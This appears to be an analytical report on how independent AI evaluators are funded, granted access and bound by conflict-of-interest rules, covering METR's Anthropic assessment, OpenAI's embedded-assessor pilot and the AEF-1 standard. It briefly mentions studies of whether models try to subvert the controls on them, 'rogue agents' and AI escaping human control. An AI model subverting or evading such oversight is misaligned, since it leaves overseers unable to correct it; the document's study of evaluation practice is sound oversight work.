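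Hiring another big consultancy might not help, because Anthropic lists Deloitte and PwC, as well as Accenture, among the partners that help large companies use Claude. Accenture also announced a similar deal with OpenAI days before its December 2025 deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Business with both rivals gives Accenture less reason to favour either, but also a reason to conclude that AI products in general are safe to buy.

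### Evaluators that refuse or limit company money

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all of its outside testers, though some decline. It pays in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. Offering payment to everyone is better than rewarding favourites. But the document doesn't identify which testers accepted, so readers can't tell from it which findings came from paid work.

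Evaluators have adopted quite different funding policies. The table draws on Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Epoch AI's *Funders*, and statements by METR and Anthropic. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests, and *Funders* lists its income.

| Evaluator | Payment from AI companies | Other financial ties to them |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic pays for evaluations | Sells services built on Claude |
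| METR | None | Has used companies' models free of charge |
| Transluce | None in 2025, and no paid evaluations by November 2026 | In 2025, 32% of revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees |
| Epoch AI | Has worked under contract for AI companies | Invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares |

METR's free model use creates a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would. The credits cover one cost of testing the company's models, so METR makes no profit from them and could not use them to pay its staff. If the company ended the relationship, METR would lose its access but little money. The credits could still influence which tests METR chooses, because an evaluator with free use of one company's model may study it more thoroughly than a rival's.

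Refusing company money leaves an evaluator with less to spend on staff. Gyges argues that METR, apart from its social ties, has too few staff to be a serious check on Anthropic. Accenture can hire on a scale that a charity can't match. A small evaluator that refuses fees may write an honest report about the few things it had time to examine, but the rest will go unexamined or be left to firms that accept fees.

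Transluce describes its donations from AI company employees as unrestricted gifts from personal holdings. The employers don't control these gifts, and Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control. But the gifts made up 38% of its revenue in 2025. Employees of AI companies often own shares in their employer, so a damaging report could make the donors poorer and less able to give, even if none of them resented it.

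Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, which let outsiders consider that possibility. But it counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money, so the 32% would exclude someone who left Anthropic last year with a large block of shares. Evaluators should report donations from people with large holdings in AI companies, wherever they work now.

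### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath shows why an evaluator should disclose its funding early. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI's paper on the test did not disclose OpenAI's support for the work until after this announcement.

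In January 2025 people learned that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

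Epoch AI also prepared a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it tested the publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This score does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. But people had more reason to suspect cheating because they had learned so late who paid for the test and who held the answers.

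Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and its list of collaborations includes further FrontierMath work with OpenAI in 2026, including a data audit. The episode shows that funding can compromise a test without biasing anyone's judgement, since OpenAI paid for the test and also got early access to the questions. An evaluator that accepts money to build a test should settle in writing, before the work begins, who will see the answers and when everyone involved may talk about the funding.

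### Donors with shares in AI companies

Charitable money can free an evaluator from relying on funding from the companies it tests, but in AI much of that money comes from a few people, some of whom have ties to those companies. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and has reportedly since moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

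*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, traces these ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but objected that nothing guaranteed that it couldn't.

The article's totals may be unreliable. It says that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the traceable funding, but later gives the same figure for the funder's spending on all causes since 2011. It also estimates that Anthropic's founders have pledged up to $37.8 billion to charity and calls this roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than 100 times as much.

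Individual evaluators' accounts are better evidence of dependence. Epoch AI lists grants from Coefficient Giving worth about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The grants make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, though the list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and income from contracts. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article. It drew on its savings to keep working. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving now funds Redwood.

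An organisation in that position has good reason to care what one funder thinks. The opening example applies equally if a foundation makes the renewal decision, but a company usually wants a favourable report about its own product, while a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks may prefer an alarming one. A donor who has these worries and also owns shares in such a company has conflicting motives, and nobody can say in advance which will be stronger.

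Evidence from credit rating suggests that a backer's investments can affect an evaluator's judgements. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, two investment firms that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important stakes. The gap was larger for larger stakes and for those held longer. Better information at Moody's did not explain the gap.

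The comparison is imperfect because donors don't own the evaluators they support. But it suggests that an evaluator should check whether a funder makes AI models and also find out what its main funders own.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, is an example of how little one can conclude from an evaluator's ties alone. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings method. Anthropic has consistently ranked first, but SaferAI has also cut its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The cuts are evidence against simple favouritism, but someone without these ties would have to repeat the ratings to find out whether the ranking is right.

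Coefficient Giving has itself argued that the field needs more funders. METR has found some, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Other evaluators may find it harder to add donors without links to AI, because much of the new money will come from the industry. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An evaluator could then have dozens of donors whose fortunes all depended on those two companies.

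### If the company has to pay

Many evaluators will have to take company money until someone sets up a pooled fund or a government pays. They can still reduce what they stand to lose by publishing an adverse report, but the obvious way to do so can backfire.

A longer contract keeps the company from leaving after one bad year, but it can also increase what the evaluator loses by publishing an adverse report. Suppose the evaluator in the opening example had five-year contracts with the same profit and the same chances of renewal. If the company judged it only on the last report, the evaluator could criticise the company freely in the early years. But each renewal would be worth far more, so an adverse report in the final year would cost the evaluator about $6.3 million instead of $3.8 million. If the company held a bad first-year report against the evaluator at renewal, that report would cost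 it about $4.1 million.

A single fixed term with no renewal works better, provided that the company can't end it early or hire the evaluator for anything else soon afterwards. An adverse report then can't lose the evaluator any business with that company, but it could still lose them business with others. Gujarat's auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but a reputation for leniency could help them win work at the next one. If only a few AI companies buy evaluations, they will all know which evaluators are lenient.

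Another option is to let the company pay while someone else, such as a regulator, decides whether to renew the contract. The evaluator should also limit the share of its income that comes from any one company, counting money from the company's shareholders and staff. An evaluator can afford to lose a client that provides 5% of its income, but losing one that provides 50% may force it to dismiss half its staff, and the staff will know that when they write the report.

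A low fee can also be a sign of inadequate work. In Gujarat, when an audit cost less than the laboratory work it required, this was a sign that nobody had done the laboratory work. An AI evaluator could publish its fee, along with the staff hours and computing budget it used. Readers could then give less weight to a finding of "no evidence of danger" if the company had paid for two weeks of work on a question that needed three months.

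## Agreeing access and publication rights

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company's permission to see its private models and records. Their agreement sets out what the evaluator may examine and what it may tell the public. The evaluator should settle the difficult terms before the company announces the partnership, because afterwards the company already has the credit for inviting outsiders in and has less reason to compromise.

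### What the evaluator may examine

The agreed scope limits what an evaluator can find and report. An evaluator that agrees to study one training run can write a flawless report about it and still miss a worse problem in another. The one-week limit on the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in carried the same risk. A narrow scope is easier to defend if the evaluator may ask to follow a lead outside it and may publish the company's answer.

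The two sides also have to agree on which models the evaluator will test. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, called *checkpoints*, and a harmful behavior may appear in some of these but not in the finished model. Suppose it appears in two checkpoints out of ten. An evaluator that receives three of the ten at random has a 47% chance of getting neither. A company that knew which two showed the behavior could withhold them. The evaluator should therefore see a list of all the checkpoints and choose its own.

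If a company provides only a summary of its records, such as test results, monitoring logs and staff surveys, the evaluator may repeat mistakes that nobody could detect from the summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. METR had seen some non-public material, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on what Anthropic presented.

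Staff can tell an evaluator things that aren't in the records, such as why the company dropped a planned test. But if the company picks the interviewees, it can leave out the one engineer who argued against a release, and the evaluator may never hear that objection even if everyone interviewed answers honestly.

Evaluators need time to correct their mistakes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator in a hurry may report that a model failed a dangerous task when the testing software was at fault. It may also have no time to repeat a test whose alarming result was a fluke. But longer tests require more support from the company's staff and may delay the release.

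### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale for the access evaluators need to test for dangerous abilities. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and retrain it to find out what it can do.

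The type of access can determine whether an evaluator finds a rare fault. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in a thousand tries, an evaluator that asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tries. An evaluator that can read the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs may need only one calculation, provided it knows which answer to look for.

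The scale combines the type of model access with the amount of information the company provides about the model:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be enough | Matching phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities | "The state of the art" |
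| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can be any of the three kinds named in the table. The Code doesn't specify what each kind requires in practice, so Charnock and colleagues matched them to their own access levels. This is their proposal, not an official interpretation, and they expect the standards may change.

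The names are easy to misread because, on this mapping, a company that follows "best practice" gives the least access of the three. A reader who sees that phrase in a system card should check whether the evaluator could do more than ask the model questions.

Real agreements don't always fit one level. METR saw a great deal of information at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 but had limited access to unreleased models. An evaluator should therefore report its model access, information and time separately. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions, requires enough technical access to assess the evaluation's subject. Black-box access can meet that condition if the question is simple enough.

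### Confidentiality and redaction

Companies have sound reasons for wanting secrecy. An evaluator that works with several competitors may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up many of its credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data through a part of its system it had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

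Some precautions don't limit what the public learns. For example, an evaluator can read sensitive files on the company's premises, using an account that expires when the work ends. A *redaction right*, which is the company's contractual power to remove material from the evaluator's public report, does limit what the public learns. Readers never learn of a conclusion the company removes, and if it removes only the evidence, they can't judge how strongly to believe the conclusion.

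A right to redact "non-public information" is very broad, because an embedded evaluator goes inside the company to learn things that aren't public. The evaluator should try to limit the right to specific categories, such as trade secrets and security details, and ask for a written reason each time the company uses it.

A report can omit evidence without redacting it, so counting the redactions won't show how much is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February risk report. But Anthropic had based much of the report on evidence it did not include, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

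The parties also need a way to settle disputes. If the company makes the final decision on a redaction, the evaluator can only accept it, complain publicly or abandon the report. An outside arbiter who can read the disputed passage would give the evaluator a better option. The agreement should also set a deadline for the company's comments. A company can reasonably want time to fix a fault before the public hears about it, but without a deadline the report may come out after the company has replaced the model.

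### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was subject to a broad redaction right. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

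Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could study performance figures for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for METR only on 15 October, about nine weeks into the assessment, so the assessment is a poor guide to what that kind of access can produce.

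METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors'. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. All the estimates point to some acceleration, so it is much more certain that there was an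 acceleration than how large it was.

Readers can't do much to narrow that range using the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note on redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

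These disclosures let readers know that evidence is missing, but readers still can't see it. According to METR, much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most useful on evidence like that, but no outsider can offer one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is still at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. If so, an evaluator's verdict depends much more on judgement than an accountant's does, and the public has more need to see the reasoning behind it.

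Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason deserves some weight, because if the evidence reveals how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and an outsider can't tell which passages the company removed for safety and which for commercial reasons.

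Redactions have mattered less in other METR reports. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed three kinds of material that METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. This may be because METR could show what GPT-5 was able to do without explaining how OpenAI had built it, whereas the evidence about Anthropic's research contained many trade secrets.

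Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

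Byrne points out that Anthropic could show the committee the report without publishing it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, but its stated reason concerns other AI developers, and the committee isn't one. An evaluator could avoid this kind of dispute if the original agreement named an outside body to receive the full report.

### The August risk report

METR's access to private records also exposed a problem that the public could not have found. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

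METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, but it gave readers the impression of a more comfortable margin than Anthropic had in private.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and METR still published the criticism. An evaluator with only the public report would have had nothing to compare that report with.

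### OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November was more limited, and each of its four assessors had a different assignment.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. It will work in two stages and publish a report on each. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a later assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

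Goodfire, which OpenAI had reportedly considered buying, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work shouldn't count as an independent check in the same sense as the other three's.

OpenAI controls who can join an evaluation team and whom evaluators can speak to freely. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could also use them to exclude a persistent critic, so an evaluator should disclose any refusals. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive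 conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Apollo Research can't publish information from employees, even from an approved conversation, unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls *attestation*, or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would have to find evidence in records it might not have access to. Without that evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how that limited its conclusions.

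Attestation prevents an evaluator from publishing rumors, and the public can hold the company to a statement it has confirmed. But it also gives the company a veto over facts that only its employees know. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who talked, for example if only two people were on duty at the time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by first looking for the same fact in the records.

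NPR reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter because employees wrote most of them without expecting an evaluator to read them. They also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably limit evaluators to searching particular channels or dates, but refusing all access is harder to justify.

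OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to meet employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's terms partly support this, since its staff can read the raw chains of thought of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

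The lack of standards is a good reason to start small, but Altman knew about it when he made the promise. An employee can message a colleague without asking permission, so in that respect the pilot does not offer employee-like access.

OpenAI's redaction terms are somewhat better than its terms on interviews. It may ask Apollo Research to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. In practice, unfavourable findings will often contain confidential information, since the details of a safety failure are usually confidential. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal-only models that it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee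 is a more independent arbiter than OpenAI's executives, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company.

OpenAI also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between conflicting jobs, such as evaluating a company and then working for it. It protects the findings only if it lasts longer than an assessor is likely to plan ahead and covers the people who do the evaluations as well as their managers.

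The table compares the two cases. It draws on accounts by METR, Lorica, Apollo Research, Transluce, Mowshowitz and NPR.

| Term | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | OpenAI's pilot, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A separate question about alignment or monitoring for each assessor |
| Models and checkpoints | Data on unreleased models, but no unrestricted access to them | Selected models; checkpoints for Apollo Research and METR |
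| Records | Test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys | Selected training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff interviews | About 15 | Pre-approved contacts for Apollo Research; no internal Slack for any assessor |
| Time | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Apollo Research: four months, six people. Transluce: six weeks |
| Confidentiality | Applied to any non-public information | For Apollo Research, also covers what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it |
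| Redaction | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | OpenAI may request it, but for Apollo Research not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR could tell the public about redactions | Transluce can go to executives, then to a board committee |
| Publication | Main conclusions published on 5 November | Two reports from Apollo Research; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
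| Future access | Anthropic announced "employee-like" access in October | Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will put in roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with fewer than 30 for METR at Anthropic. OpenAI's terms are also more detailed. But METR has already published an unwelcome finding under Anthropic's terms, while nobody will know how OpenAI uses its powers until the first reports appear.

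### The dismissed researchers

An agreement that allows interviews can still fail if employees are afraid to speak. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was its technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

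OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called the violations a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

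Korbak did make that link, saying OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been discussing safety commitments with people outside the company. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

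Wang's case seems unrelated to METR. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. But OpenAI's other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong either, and those who want to keep their jobs may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. An evaluator can report that it interviewed 15 people, but it won't know who else would have come forward.

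The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI included METR in its November pilot, so the first fear did not come true. It is harder to tell whether the dismissal led to restrictions, because OpenAI might have offered the same limited terms anyway.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved contacts makes this clear for the people on it. It may make speaking up riskier for everyone else, because an employee who contacts an assessor privately can no longer claim that the rules were unclear. An evaluator should ask for a written promise that the company won't punish anyone for answering its questions in good faith, and for a way to hear from people who aren't on the list.

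### Fear of losing access

Evaluators, too, can be afraid of losing access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that gave it access, and few other companies build the kind of models it studies. If two or three of these partners stopped cooperating, METR could keep all its donors and still have much less to evaluate. The previous section described how an evaluator can lose future contracts by publishing an adverse report, and it can lose future access in the same way.

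No report can reveal the criticism an evaluator left out because it expected the company to object. METR can disclose what Anthropic removed from its draft, but such disclosures don't cover criticism an evaluator never wrote. The evaluator's staff may not even realize they are holding back. They might drop a line of inquiry because it seems unlikely to get past the company's reviewers, and later remember this as a sensible use of limited time.

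There is some evidence that evaluators don't always lose access after publishing criticism. Eleven days after METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August report, OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors. But OpenAI may not have minded criticism of a competitor. METR's main finding was also at least partly welcome to Anthropic, since White cited the pace of progress as the reason Amodei had called for companies to slow down. A better test would be whether a company invites an evaluator back after a report that embarrasses the company and supports only its critics' arguments.

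Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI should end around the middle of January 2027. The two organisations plan to begin a fuller assessment early that year but have not finalised the details, so Transluce could be writing its report while negotiating access for the follow-up. It has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined during the pilot. It could do the same for the follow-up, or ask OpenAI to agree the follow-up's terms before seeing the report.

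## Writing and checking conflict-of-interest rules

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with ties that give an evaluator a reason to prefer one finding to another. For example, an evaluation organization can negotiate excellent access to an AI company and then assign the work to someone who hopes to be hired there.

The most obvious tie is owning shares in the rated company. Another is having worked for the company, working there now or waiting for a job offer from it. The rules also need to cover relatives, close friends, the evaluator's donors and the rated company's competitors, who may profit from a harsh report.

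### Disclosure, recusal and prohibition

*Disclosure* means telling readers about a tie and letting them decide how far to trust the report. *Recusal* takes the person with the tie off the work while colleagues carry on. *Prohibition* bars an evaluator with the tie from doing the evaluation. Recusal works only for ties that belong to individuals. If the company being evaluated owns half the evaluator, for example, every colleague has the same conflict.

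Disclosure is the least demanding rule, but it can backfire. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more for higher guesses. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't have to, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers had no reputation to protect, so professional evaluators may behave better. But readers of an AI evaluation, like the guessers, can't tell from a disclosed tie how much to adjust.

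Disclosure may be enough when the evaluator's tie to the company is small or old, or when outsiders can repeat the test. It is too weak when someone who shapes the findings can still gain from a favourable report on a model that nobody else can examine.

### What AEF-1 requires

Early adopters of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluates Anthropic's models. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard, so some of the people it binds helped write it. That is common in professional standards, but it makes outside criticism more valuable.

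The main provisions on conflicts, partly quoted in Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, are these:

- Section 2.2 says that the rated company must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
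- Section 2.4(3) covers equity, including a stake that a competitor of the rated company holds in the evaluator.
- Section 2.4(5), which the checklist at the end repeats, asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the rated company or a direct competitor.

Section 2.2 is a prohibition, while Section 2.4 relies on disclosure. The policy that each evaluator writes under Section 2.3 governs most decisions about recusal.

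Evaluators can add their own conflict-of-interest rules to AEF-1, as Transluce does. Its policy removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. Board members and supervised contractors must follow the same rules as employees. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers. However, the policy doesn't put a figure on "significant", and another evaluator could adopt AEF-1 with a weaker policy. Anyone relying on an evaluator should therefore read its policy, even if it claims to follow AEF-1.

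### The Forum's five conditions

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more than is in AEF-1. The first condition covers independence, including the bans on ownership and on payment that depends on the findings. The second is that companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

The third condition is transparency about methods, findings and the terms of access. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact information only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The fourth condition is protection for evaluators from retaliation. The fifth is the access that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with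 staff. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo Research does not meet this fifth condition.

These conditions would not have prevented every dispute described so far. Anthropic could argue that the evidence it removed from METR's report was intellectual property and that publishing it would endanger the public. The letter includes no process for checking such an argument.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would probably satisfy Section 2.2 of AEF-1, because Anthropic does not control Accenture, but it seems to violate the letter's ban on "other significant commercial business". Accenture could argue that its Claude business is small relative to its total revenue, but the letter doesn't define "significant" as a share of revenue. To clearly meet the letter's condition, Accenture would have to give up that business, or Anthropic would have to find another evaluator.

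### Shared donors and shared staff

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who tracks the links between AI companies and academic research, has published two critiques of the Forum. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to a network in which the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

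Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the same donors paid for "Cleaner Futures" to evaluate them. The comparison is a fair test of whether the arrangement looks like a conflict of interest, but it is weaker evidence that the evaluators have been captured, because people in this network may be more inclined to alarm than to leniency.

Overlap between evaluators can also lead them to miss the same faults, even when neither is lenient. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI chose both organisations as assessors. Suppose two evaluators each miss a certain fault 20% of the time. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they think so alike that they make the same mistakes. Hiring two organisations with the same background may therefore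 add less than the Forum intends with its second condition.

People involved in the Forum's work replied to the first critique by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published the second critique on 3 December.

### An evaluator in job talks

Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only current employment. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

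Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as evidence of the job talks, so METR told readers more than that question required. The general duty in Section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers job talks anyway. But the specific question doesn't ask about them, and an evaluator in a hurry may answer only the checklist.

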